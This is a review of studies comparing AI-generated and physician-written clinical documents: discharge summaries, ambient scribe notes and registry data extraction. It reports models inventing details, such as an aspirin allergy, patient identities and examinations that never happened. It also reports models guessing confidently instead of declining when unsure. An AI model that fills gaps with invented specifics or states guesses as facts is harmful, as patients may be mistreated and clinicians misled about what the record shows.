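Doctors' summaries contain errors too. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), published in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, reports a study in which 22 physicians compared doctors' narratives of 100 hospital stays in San Francisco with narratives from GPT-4 Turbo, without knowing which was which. They rated the two about equally for quality and had no clear preference. The model's narratives contained more errors on average (2.91 against 1.82), and omissions accounted for most of the difference. Fabrications were about as common in the doctors' narratives (0.31 per narrative) as in the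 model's (0.23). Some of the doctors' fabrications may be things they knew but never recorded.

Errors in the model's narratives were typically no more harmful than those in the doctors'. Six of the model's errors and five of the doctors' had the potential for permanent harm or worse, and all but one of these 11 were omissions. Because the model's narratives had more errors, reviewers gave them a higher average score for potential harm, 0.84 compared with 0.36 for the doctors' on a scale from 0 to 7. Both averages are below the score for mild, temporary distress.

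*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) tested the Groningen tool, which used GPT-4o, on 292 discharges in 16 departments. For each discharge, two clinicians rated the doctor's summary and the model's without knowing which was which. Both clinicians would have trusted the doctor's summary in 95.5% of cases and the model's unedited one in 85.3%. They rejected nine of the model's summaries outright and none of the doctors'. They noticed no fabrications, but they did not have the patients' charts, so they could have recognised only implausible ones.

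In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025) used 70 invented primary care records, each with ten consultations. GPT-4 and a family doctor each summarised every record in about 100 words, for a colleague to read before seeing the patient. Other doctors gave the human summaries 7.39 out of 10 on average and the model's 7.00. They found 12 inaccuracies in the doctors' summaries and 11 in the model's. They called only one of these a fabrication. The model correctly reported that a doctor had raised the dose of a diabetes drug, but invented the reason, which was that the disease was getting worse. The patient had tolerated the starting dose, and the repeat blood test had not yet taken place.

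The NYU Langone study, published in *JAMA Network Open*, added an editing step. Ten trainee doctors had ten minutes to read each chart and three minutes to improve each hospital course, without knowing whether a model or the patient's own doctors had written it. They changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the doctors'. Senior physicians then compared the edited versions. They found the model's more complete, but judged that the doctors' version had fewer fabrications in 26% of comparisons and the model's had fewer in only 9.5%. Most of these differences were slight. Still, the trainees left more fabrications in the model's drafts, so a draft that needs less editing is not necessarily more accurate. Three minutes may have been too short, and the trainees did not know the patients. Small and colleagues did not measure how much harm the remaining errors could do.

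| Study | Model | Which text was longer or less selective? | Which was more complete? | Which had fewer false statements? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* | GPT-4 Turbo | Doctors' | Doctors' | Doctors' for inaccuracies, similar for fabrications |
| Mehri and colleagues | GPT-4o | Doctors' (204 words against 124) | Doctors' | Similar, but raters had no chart |
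| Shemtob and colleagues | GPT-4 | Model's | Model's | Similar |
| Small and colleagues, after editing | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Model's (237 words against 207) | Model's | Doctors' |

In all four studies, the longer or less selective text was also more complete. Four studies cannot prove that length explains the difference, but they suggest that a team whose summaries omit too much should first try asking for longer ones. The drawback is that longer summaries can include superfluous content. In Shemtob and colleagues' study, raters agreed that the summary was free of such content in 92% of ratings of the doctors' summaries, but in only 41% of ratings of the model's.

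A somewhat newer model, GPT-4.1, did better in Spain. In *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports*, Velásquez-Villegas, Alonso Solís and colleagues (2026) had ten family doctors rate 120 pairs of reports. The model's unedited reports averaged 8.14 out of 10, and the hospital doctors' reports averaged 7.30. However, the raters knew which reports came from the model, and only one rater judged each pair, so their opinions of AI may have affected the scores.

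### Summaries built into the record system

Some summaries are only for a doctor who is about to see the patient and never become part of the record. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, studied a tool from the record-system supplier Epic that writes such summaries at UC San Diego Health. Ten emergency and primary care physicians tried it on recent patients' records in August and September 2024 and wrote comments on 147 summaries.

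The comments included 71 instances of praise, 46 complaints about missing information and 20 about confusing content, but only five reports of fabricated or wrong information. Doctors commented only on what they noticed and chose to mention, so these counts are not error rates. The tool used the original GPT-4 of March 2023, which had a context window of only 8,192 tokens, and one doctor complained that just two notes fitted. A larger window would help with that but would not prevent every omission. In one case the tool's input included a note about a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, but the summary still left the transplant out. Kahl and colleagues suspect that the supplier's use of a single prompt for all specialties contributed to the omissions.

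One of the five errors concerned aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. According to the physician's comment, the cardiology note described it as severe and the summary described it as moderate, though the article's discussion appears to describe the reverse. Doctors use this grade when they decide whether to replace the valve, so a mistake in either direction could affect treatment. A doctor who had not read the cardiology note would have no reason to doubt the summary, because the sentence would read just as smoothly with either word.

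### Doctors probably miss many omissions

A reader can check a false statement by looking for its source, but can only find an omission by going through the chart, deciding what matters and checking whether the summary includes it. Studies that rely on doctors to report omissions are therefore likely to undercount them.

A newer Stanford study, *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the undercount may be large. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write hospital-course summaries for 25 patients. Software then picked out up to ten facts per patient that seemed to be missing from the summary, and two physicians decided whether each omission mattered. Summaries had an average of 5.6 omissions that at least one physician said mattered. In the MedAgentBrief pilot, which used the same model, doctors had reported omissions in only a quarter of drafts. The two figures are not directly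 comparable, because the summarising systems differed and reviewers may have been more likely to confirm an omission when software had already suggested it. It is also unclear how many omissions the same method would find in doctors' own summaries.

Fabrications can also be common. Lin and colleagues cite an evaluation of GPT-4 summaries of emergency visits in which 42% contained fabrications and 47% contained omissions. Developers have since replaced every model in these studies, and newer models may do better. A hospital still has to measure its own system, because even a more capable model cannot summarise a result that is missing from its input.

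### Where the benefit lies

The best-supported use is a first draft that a doctor then corrects. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small randomised trial in Kyoto, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) gave 17 doctors in an eye department six invented patient records. When doctors edited a model's draft, the documents were better in most respects than those they wrote alone, while unedited drafts were the worst. The drafts came from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model the developers chose for speed. But editing does not always improve a draft. In a study reported by JUCM, an urgent-care journal, discharge notes edited by doctors scored slightly lower for correctness than the model's original drafts (4.38 against 4.45 out of 5), though both scored higher than notes doctors wrote alone.

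Evidence on whether AI drafts save doctors time is mixed. In the study that JUCM reports, the median time for a discharge note fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds. In Kyoto, doctors given drafts spent about a minute less on discharge summaries and almost a minute more on referral letters, but neither difference was statistically significant. Veeva's *The accuracy and efficacy of large language model written hospital course summaries* describes a larger trial that randomly assigns real discharges at a university hospital to AI-assisted or manual writing and measures how long doctors take. Until such trials have results, a hospital should not cut staff or raise patient numbers because it expects AI to save time.

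A summary can also help a doctor get to know an unfamiliar patient. The family doctors in Shemtob and colleagues' study took a median of seven minutes to read one record, and a standard UK appointment lasts ten minutes. At Stanford, one physician found the drafts most useful for complicated patients she met shortly before discharge. One draft drew her attention to an anaemia that had little to do with the admission but that the family doctor needed to know about. Such a summary can show the doctor which parts of the chart to open first.

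Any saving in mental effort depends on how much the doctor has to correct. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* describes a breast surgery clinic that used GPT-4o, where clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of summaries and found 45% not thorough enough. The researchers could not show that the tool reduced mental load.

### What to check first

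A doctor with only a few minutes to review a summary should first check the kinds of information that models got wrong in these studies and that could change treatment.

1. **Allergies.** This was the only part of the Spanish reports in which the hospital doctors did better. The model tended to use stock phrases that did not make clear whether anyone had confirmed the absence of allergies. The doctor should compare the summary with the allergy field in the record.
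2. **Drugs that the team started, stopped or switched.** The reason needs checking as well as the name and dose, as the antibiotic and diabetes examples show.
3. **The plan after discharge.** Of the 20 least complete summaries in Groningen, nine lacked the management plan. Plans for long-standing conditions are easy to overlook because they had little to do with the admission.
4. **The last day and any late results.** The doctor should look at everything that happened after the system wrote its draft, and at laboratory and pathology results that no note mentions.
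5. **Severity and certainty.** The doctor should compare grades such as "moderate" with the specialist's note, and make sure that a suspected diagnosis has not become a firm one.
6. **The order of events.** This deserves particular attention if the system writes its summary from other summaries.

For the first four checks, it is better to open the record before reading the draft, because a reviewer cannot tell from a fluent paragraph what is missing. The same checks are worth making on summaries doctors write themselves. In the San Francisco study, the doctors' five most dangerous errors were all omissions.

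## Drafting notes from recorded consultations

An AI scribe drafts a note from a recorded consultation, whereas a discharge summary condenses existing notes. If the clinic has deleted the recording and transcript, a later reader has no source to check the scribe's note against. About 40% of family doctors in the UK say they have used a scribe, according to the Usher Institute's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences*.

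### From speech to signed note

Errors can enter at the first stage, the recording. If a doctor examines a knee in silence, the software has no findings to write down. The microphone also picks up people other than the patient. Clinicians quoted in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described drafts that gave a patient their spouse's transplant history, or included a discussion of a chemotherapy order because a nurse had come in to update messages for another patient. Interpreters add another risk. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits with scripted interpreting mistakes, and more than half of the mistakes reached the notes.

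Speech recognition software then turns the sound into text. Developers measure its accuracy by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. Professional human transcribers have a rate of around 6%, according to a review by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), *For the record*. The measure counts every word equally, so a transcript with a low rate can still contain a dangerous mistake. In one test that the review cites, the software changed an instruction for a patient to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. That mistake is odd enough for a reader to notice. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* reports one that is harder to notice, in which "upper right canine" became "upper left canine".

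O'Kane and colleagues report that the software often mishears or drops "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be a patient's only reply to a question about allergies. It also makes more mistakes with non-native English speakers, and more with Black patients than with white patients. Most scribes also label who is speaking, and *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* explains that a wrong label can turn a clinician's question into a patient's statement. For example, "Any chest pain?" could be recorded as the patient reporting chest pain.

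In the third stage, a language model receives the transcript, sometimes with parts of the patient's record, and writes a note under set headings. It has to select what matters, and products differ in what they include. In research that O'Kane and colleagues cite, only 35.8% of statements were consistent between different scribes' notes on the same consultation. The other statements weren't necessarily wrong, since two competent doctors would also write different notes, but a clinic that changes supplier should expect its records to change too.

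Finally, the clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs it, which can remove many errors. The same review cites a study of notes produced by speech recognition in which human checking cut the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, almost half of a standard ten-minute UK appointment.

### Time and burnout in trials

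The best evidence on benefits comes from a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties to one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. The trial ran for two months from November 2024. The table gives each scribe's effect compared with usual note-writing, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

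| Measure | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent writing notes | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Mini-Z survey of burnout and working conditions (10 to 50, higher is better) | +2.83 (+1.28 to +4.37) | +2.69 (+1.14 to +4.23) |
| Task load (0 to 400, lower is better) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4, lower is better) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

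Only Nabla clearly saved time, but the two intervals overlap so much that the trial doesn't show Nabla to be faster than DAX. Doctors used their scribes in only about a third of visits, so the saving per recorded visit may be larger. The survey results favour both products but are weaker evidence, because the doctors knew whether they had a scribe. Lukac and colleagues want larger trials to confirm the survey results.

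The doctors also rated, on a five-point scale, how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies. The averages were 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, close to "occasionally". There was one report of a mild adverse event. The ratings cover only the errors doctors noticed, because the trial did not include an audit of the notes.

A second randomised trial took place at UW Health in Wisconsin. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports that 66 clinicians joined in three waves of 22. The waves started at different times, and clinicians still waiting served as the comparison group. Documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day, and work exhaustion also fell, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

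A much larger study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026), compared changes in working time among 8,581 clinicians at five US academic centres, 1,809 of whom gained access to a scribe. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, access to a scribe was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation, a fall of about 10%, and 13 fewer minutes in the record system overall, a fall of 3%. Work outside clinic hours did not change significantly. Clinicians with a scribe saw about one extra patient every two weeks.

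Saving 16 minutes in eight hours comes to 40 seconds per patient if appointments last 20 minutes. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved about 27 minutes, but only a third of those with access used it that much. At four of the five centres, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, so those who had one may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that some of the time saved on writing went into other work, such as checking documentation or answering patients' messages. The saving therefore already excludes the time clinicians spent checking, but the study did not measure how thorough that checking was. More careful checking would probably have reduced the saving.

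Doctors often overestimate how much time they save. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most reported saving hours each week, but the record system showed a saving of 13.6 minutes a day in note writing, or little more than an hour over five days. That figure came only from frequent users, and burnout in the whole group did not change significantly.

Other studies report large falls in burnout. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, but this was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes that month may have contributed. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* pools results from several studies and finds that a new site could plausibly see no improvement in burnout. Rebecca Mishuris, the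 senior researcher on the five-centre study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that the time savings probably can't fully explain the changes in burnout. Part of the relief may come from looking at the patient instead of the keyboard.

### A census of three commercial scribes

Finding the errors that doctors miss requires comparing notes with what people said. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) did this in August 2026 for three unnamed commercial scribes. They work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in showing that scribes need evaluation. They have published their prompts and findings so that others can repeat the work.

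None of the 142 consultations was live care. Fifty-seven were recordings of UK clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were simulated US clinic visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. Two scribes received audio. The third received transcripts and wrote two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565 notes. None of the scribes had access to a patient record.

A language model, Claude Opus 5, searched every note 12 times and proposed 13,678 possible errors. It rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different developers then examined each of these, with instructions to reject it if they could reasonably defend the note, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings. Different searches often found the same mistake, and Fox and colleagues estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors.

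At least one verified failure appeared in 177 notes (31.3%). Excluding invented identities and dates, which a linked patient record might have prevented, the rate was 24.8%. A clinic can't assume its own rate would match either figure, partly because the result depends on how readily the reviewing models flag problems. When one of them was instructed to flag problems more readily, it found something to correct in 97% of a sample of the same notes. The rates for the three products ranged from 21% to 42%, but the products can't be fairly ranked because they did not all receive the consultations in the same form.

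A doctor on the research team confirmed 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an outside clinician confirmed 12 of 12. They also reviewed 13 possible errors that the models had rejected and judged all of them real. Either the strict count leaves out many real errors, or the reviewers tended to agree with whatever they were shown.

The table gives the five largest groups of failures and one rare but instructive one.

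| Failure | Distinct errors (estimate) | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing allergies and drugs | 47 | 33 | The doctor allows up to two paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note halves the dose |
| Invented name or sex | 49 | 34 | A patient called John Smith becomes a 32-year-old woman |
| Missing diagnosis (one product only) | 32 | 22 | The doctor suspects gastroenteritis, and the note contains only the advice |
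| Invented date | 20 | 17 | "Yesterday" becomes 9 August 2026 |
| Examination that never happened | 13 | 10 | A note from a telephone call contains examination findings |
| Retracted treatment recorded as given | 2 | 1 | The doctor changes their mind about a splint, and the note records it as applied |

In one telephone call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient but could not. The note still had a physical examination section that described the patient's rash. A colleague who read it later would think that someone had seen the rash, and might not ask for a photograph or an appointment.

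In one consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still, then immediately corrected this to a brace. Two of the scribes still recorded the splint as applied. A reviewer who searched the transcript for "thumb spica" would find it and might approve the note. All the evidence for this error comes from that consultation, so its frequency is unknown.

The most dangerous example may be an invented allergy. A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a heart attack, and a doctor who trusted the note might withhold it. The scribe invented names and sexes similarly, by filling a gap with a specific answer instead of marking it as unknown. A buyer can test a product for this by running a consultation with one inaudible answer through it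 and checking whether the draft marks the gap.

Fox and colleagues advise clinicians to check most closely the allergies and drugs, any examination findings, the patient's identity if the record doesn't supply it, and whether the note contains the diagnosis they gave. Clinicians should also look for plans recorded as already done. In one case, the note said an ECG had been performed when the patient still had to book it. The clinician's check matters even more in Great Britain, because the regulator relies on it when it treats scribes that only summarise consultations as outside medical device law.

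The census did not include notes that doctors wrote themselves, and comparisons of AI and human notes elsewhere have had mixed results. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers in which the human notes scored higher on every aspect of quality. O'Kane and colleagues cite a comparison in which AI left out less than clinicians did but fabricated more and added more unnecessary detail.

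For Taylor, Jost and colleagues' *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), 31 doctors used a scribe in live care for two months in 2024 and checked 356 of their 7,545 notes. They found accidental omissions in 18%, close to the 15.4% of notes with an omission in the census. The agreement may be a coincidence, as the doctors judged their own notes from memory and probably missed some omissions. Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests of scribes the provincial government had recommended, and found that the scribes regularly produced wrong, incomplete and invented information. Those tests used only two simulated conversations.

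### Errors per sentence and errors per note

Asgari and colleagues earlier reported a far more reassuring result, with fabrications in only 1.47% of sentences in notes they produced with GPT-4. Fifty doctors checked 12,999 sentences, with two doctors reviewing each one and a senior clinician settling disagreements. They rated 44% of the fabrications as major. The study is affiliated with a company that sells this kind of software and used the team's in-house platform, but most of the difference between its result and that of the census comes from what each study counted.

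The 12,999 sentences came from 450 notes, or about 29 per note. The doctors found 191 fabrications, or one in every 68 sentences and 0.42 per note. If fabrications fell at random, about 35% of notes would contain at least one. The real share was probably lower, because fabrications clustered. One set-up, which first split the transcript into separate facts, accounted for 54 of the 191 in just 25 notes.

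The omission rate is even easier to misread because it is a percentage of the sentences in the transcript, not the note. Asgari and colleagues reported that 3.45% of transcript sentences were omitted. An average transcript had 110 sentences, so the average note had 3.8 omissions. That is nine times the number of fabrications, although the omission percentage is only a little over twice as high. About one omission in six was major. Even one of the team's better prompts left ten major omissions in 25 notes, compared with one major fabrication.

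An error rate per sentence helps a developer compare two prompts, because it distinguishes a note with one error from a note with six. A rate per note matters to doctors, who sign whole notes, because one wrong sentence about a drug can harm the patient. A buyer who hears that 98.5% of sentences are free of fabrications should ask how many sentences a typical note contains, and how many notes have at least one major error of any kind.

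The census rate of 31.3% is still not directly comparable with the 35% estimated here. Fox and colleagues counted omissions and tried to exclude trivial errors, whereas the 35% covers only fabrications, major and minor. We therefore can't tell from these similar rates whether scribes have improved since GPT-4.

### What patients notice

Some errors that clinicians sign off reach patients, who can read their notes and letters. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) combines a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults with 44 stories that people chose to send in. Several patients found errors that their clinician had missed. One, who works in health care, noticed a wrong diagnosis in a summary and had it corrected, but described the experience as very traumatising. Another, who has a communication disability, read notes that did not match what they had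 meant to say. A different patient praised their clinic letter as more accurate than some earlier ones.

The 44 volunteered stories illustrate how an error in a signed note can look to the patient, but they can't show how often AI scribes make errors. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians. In August, Stanciuc described further cases from the watchdog. One patient was told of demyelination, a type of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis, because a scribe had dropped the word "null" from a test result. In another case, the note recorded that a doctor had told a patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned.

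Patients can only help catch such errors if they know that a scribe wrote the draft. In the poll, nearly 90% of people who had had an appointment in the past year were not aware of a scribe being used, though many of their clinicians may not have used one. About four in five wanted staff to tell them and ask for consent, and 69% would be more comfortable if the clinician clearly committed to checking the note. The government's plan to introduce scribes across the health service was supported by 38% and opposed by 37%, but more people were strongly opposed (21%) than strongly in favour (11%).

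Comfort also depended on the subject. Almost half of respondents (48%) would be comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check, compared with 29% for sexual health, 28% for mental health and 23% for domestic abuse. One patient who learned about the scribe afterwards said they would have withheld some of what they told the doctor if they had known. If patients hold back in this way, the note will be incomplete even when it matches the recording, and comparing the two will not reveal what is missing. Healthwatch England recommends that clinicians switch the scribe off for sensitive topics when a patient asks. Some patients won't feel able to ask, so clinicians could offer before raising such a topic.

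## Extracting and labelling data from patient records

Registries and researchers need the same facts about every patient in the same form, but clinicians don't write their notes that way. A language model can extract an answer from a chart in seconds, but its accuracy varies widely between questions, so an average for a whole registry form can hide questions it nearly always gets wrong.

### From a question to a stored value

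The work starts with a codebook, which defines each question and explains how to settle doubtful cases. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Chen, Maddali and colleagues used GPT-4o to get yes/no answers from clinic notes about interstitial lung disease, a group of disorders that inflame or scar the lungs. Simple questions worked poorly. The first question about hospital stays counted any stay caused by worse lung symptoms, while the final version listed seven qualifying reasons, including heart failure, and excluded emergency room visits. Under another rule, if a note's history section mentioned "possible sarcoidosis" but its assessment gave a firm diagnosis, the model should follow the assessment. A lung specialist revised each set of rules about three to five times, until GPT-4o answered correctly for all ten trial patients. The team then tested the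 rules on 100 other patients. Ten charts are too few to reveal rare cases, and Chen and colleagues suspect that a larger trial group would have prevented some later errors.

The codebook also lists the permitted answers, with a separate code for missing information. *Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026), a study of ultrasound reports on endometriosis, used "NOT_MENTION". However, some fields in the clinic's own spreadsheet used both 0 and NA for "not detected" and "not recorded", so the two could not be told apart.

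Next, the team decides which documents the model will see for each question. In *Fully Automated Abstraction of Longitudinal Breast Oncology Records*, Dickerson, McClure and colleagues (2026) worked with breast cancer charts with a median length of about 3,100 pages. Their program split the documents into paragraph-sized passages and searched only the document types relevant to each question. To find the date of diagnosis, for example, it searched pathology reports first and then clinical notes. The research database did not hold scanned pages or some notes from other hospitals, so no search could find them.

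The prompt should ask for each value and the words that support it. In *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records*, Schwartz (2026) required Microsoft Copilot to do this for every pain score, and to write "Not documented" if a score was absent or ambiguous. A reviewer can then check one sentence instead of rereading the chart, and a simple program can confirm that the sentence appears in the note.

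Finally, software checks that the answer is on the permitted list, that any date is real and that every field has an entry. *Development and Validation of a Generative Artificial Intelligence-Based Pipeline*, by Carlisle, Pace and colleagues, describes a working system at the University of California, San Francisco, that runs these format checks and retries a failed request up to five times. It also keeps each version of the prompt, so a researcher can see which wording produced a value. Using GPT-4, it processed all 1,800 prostate scan reports it was given, at 0.9 cents each. Carlisle and colleagues did not measure accuracy on these reports. They relied on two earlier studies with accuracy above 95%, and still want a person to validate critical values.

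A model's answers can be correctly formatted and still be wrong. In *A Secure, Scalable Large Language Model–Based System (CIDER)*, Posta, Figler and colleagues ran the open model Qwen3-VL-32B on 2,073 Hungarian pathology reports without a single formatting error. The model agreed with the hospital's database on patients' sex 99.5% of the time, but on tumour size only 78.1% of the time.

### One registry question, worked through

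Suppose the registry asks whether the invented 68-year-old woman had a heart attack before this admission. On this question, the models that Matheson and colleagues tested were right for only 68% of patients. The codebook entry here is invented and simpler than the registry's own:

- **Yes:** a clinician diagnosed a heart attack that happened before this admission, or a test showed the scar of one. The patient's own account is not enough.
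- **No:** a clinician recorded that there was no earlier heart attack.
- **Not mentioned:** neither of these applies.
- **Conflicts:** a cardiologist's assessment overrides other notes.

Four passages in her chart bear on the answer.

| Document | Text | How the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency note, day 1 | "Reports small heart attack years ago, abroad" | Her own account, so not enough |
| Heart trace, day 1 | "Q waves, age uncertain" | Could be an old scar or the current heart attack |
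| Cardiology note, day 2 | "Old scar in inferior wall on echo. New infarct is anterior" | A test shows an earlier heart attack |
| Discharge summary, day 10 | "No previous cardiac history" | Conflicts with the cardiologist, who takes precedence |

The coded answer is "yes", with the quotation "Old scar in inferior wall on echo" and its source, the day 2 cardiology note. The software confirms that "yes" is a permitted answer and that the quoted words appear in that note.

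If the model received only the discharge summary, it would answer "no" with a genuine quotation, and the software would accept it. The model could also reach the right answer for the wrong reason, for example by answering "yes" and quoting "admitted with acute heart attack". The value is correct for this woman, but the same mistake would record a previous heart attack for every patient who arrives with a first one. A team that scores only the values would miss this fault until it came across such a patient, so it should also read some of the quotations behind correct answers.

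### The cardiac registry study

Matheson and colleagues tested this kind of work on unprocessed hospital records in August 2026. Their pilot at one medical centre covered 501 answers about three patients from a registry of implanted heart devices. They then moved to a second centre and the CathPCI registry, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 3.5 gave or declined to give 4,214 answers about 25 patients. Carta Healthcare, which has ties to all four authors, ran the study and supplied the abstractors, who set the reference answers before seeing any output.

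The models matched the reference answer exactly in 87% of cases and partly in 2%. They were wrong in 9% and declined to answer in 1%. The two abstractors initially agreed on about 98% of answers. With roughly 169 questions per patient, the models got about 15 answers wrong on each form, while the abstractors disagreed on three or four.

Before the test, the abstractors sorted the questions into six categories by how much clinical reasoning each required. The table covers the 157 questions with at least 20 answers.

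| Category | Example | Questions | Average accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication or event flag | Did the patient go home on this drug? | 62 | 96.1% | 78–100% |
| Condition present or absent | Diabetes | 41 | 94.9% | 68–100% |
| Administrative | Sex | 18 | 93.7% | 48–100% |
| Laboratory or physical measurement | Creatinine after the procedure | 10 | 90.1% | 72–100% |
| Clinical interpretation | Reason for the catheter procedure | 22 | 76.6% | 12–100% |
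| Event timing | Time of arrival | 4 | 62.0% | 20–88% |

The models made no errors on 61 of these questions. They gave the right reason for the procedure in only three of 25 patients, and the right arrival time in five. An ambulance handover, a triage note and a nurse's first entry may each record a different arrival time, and the abstractor has to work out which one the registry requires. To identify the reason for the procedure, the abstractor has to combine symptoms, the heart trace and a series of blood tests.

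The 62% accuracy for event timing is uncertain. It averages four questions, and without arrival time it would be 76%. The models received the entire chart for only three questions, all of them among these four, so the amount of text may have caused some of the errors. With 25 patients, a question with 80% measured accuracy could plausibly have a true accuracy of about 60% to 90%.

Matheson and colleagues argue that the hardest questions have a single right answer, because otherwise the abstractors would have disagreed far more often. That is persuasive for most of the form, but they did not record agreement for each question, so a few of the hardest could still lack one.

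### Why the models seldom declined

The models rarely followed the instruction to decline when unsure. They declined 0.2% of medication and event questions and 4.9% of timing questions, although more than a third of their timing answers were wrong.

Matheson and colleagues suggest that training is one cause of this guessing. Developers often score a model's answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right then gains 0.2 points on average from guessing and nothing from declining to answer, so it learns to guess. If developers deducted a point for each wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the model had more than a 50% chance of being right. An instruction in the prompt may not overcome a habit learned in training.

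The documents can also make a wrong answer look certain. A model can extract a clear time from a nurse's entry and quote "arrived 14:31" to support it, but there may be no sign that the time is wrong unless the model compares it with the ambulance record.

Asking a model the same question again may not expose a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues asked each model every question ten times. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, was wrong about 30% of the time but gave almost the same answers in every run, because the researchers had set its randomness to zero. A team therefore can't assume that an answer is safe because the model didn't decline to answer, or because it gave the same answer each time.

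### Different errors from people and models

Li and colleagues compared three models with a human research assistant on 49 endometriosis reports from a Canadian clinic. Each report had 185 fields, and an expert had checked the reference answers. The models ran on a single computer at the researchers' site, so no report went to an outside company. The best model, gpt-oss:20b, got 86.0% of fields right, compared with 98.4% for the assistant. That is about 26 wrong fields per report for the model and three for the assistant.

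The model did best on dates (97.3%) and numbers (92.7%), and worse on free text (80.0%) and fields with a fixed list of options (77.3%). For the last two, it often had to interpret a negation or match a doctor's wording to a term on the list. Because 157 of the 185 fields had fixed options, these percentages can't average to the overall 86%. They must have been calculated differently, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact values.

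The assistant rarely misunderstood a report. Most of the errors were in data entry, such as reading a nodule's three dimensions correctly but failing to split them across three fields. Software can catch many such errors, whoever makes them. It can't detect when "no nodule" has been wrongly entered as "nodule", because both are permitted answers. Li and colleagues therefore recommend that people concentrate on the fields that need interpretation. They don't report human accuracy for each type of field, so their results don't show that the model is more accurate than a person on dates or numbers.

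The model's accuracy also varied between reports, and fell below 65% on a few. Some of these had an unusual layout, and others contained many negated or conditional findings. A reviewer used to occasional errors might not expect a report with a third of its fields wrong.

Telling the model which seven fields mattered most raised average accuracy only from 87.0% to 88.8%. Chen and colleagues had more success with explicit rules. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues tested 15 models on reports from three countries. Breaking a task into linked smaller questions improved scores by about 13% on average. Models with 4 to 40 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, scored almost as well as models many times larger (0.77 against 0.78 out of 1). Specialised medical models did slightly worse,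 at 0.73. A team with a limited budget should probably improve its codebook before it pays for a larger model.

### Studies that found human-level accuracy

Several recent studies are much more favourable to AI than the registry study. In the lung disease study, seven of 12 models were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from three specialist physicians. *General-purpose large language models can achieve physician-level accuracy* reports a test of Gemini 3 Pro on liver patients' discharge summaries. Schwartz used Copilot to collect pain scores after radiation treatment for arthritis, and Dickerson and colleagues compared four models with breast cancer specialists.

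| Study | What the model received | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | One recent clinic note for each of 100 real patients | 97.5% for the best model, 96.2% for physicians | 1–2 seconds per question |
| *General-purpose large language models can achieve physician-level accuracy* | 50 simulated discharge summaries | 99.24% of 2,250 values | 13.4 times as fast as manual review |
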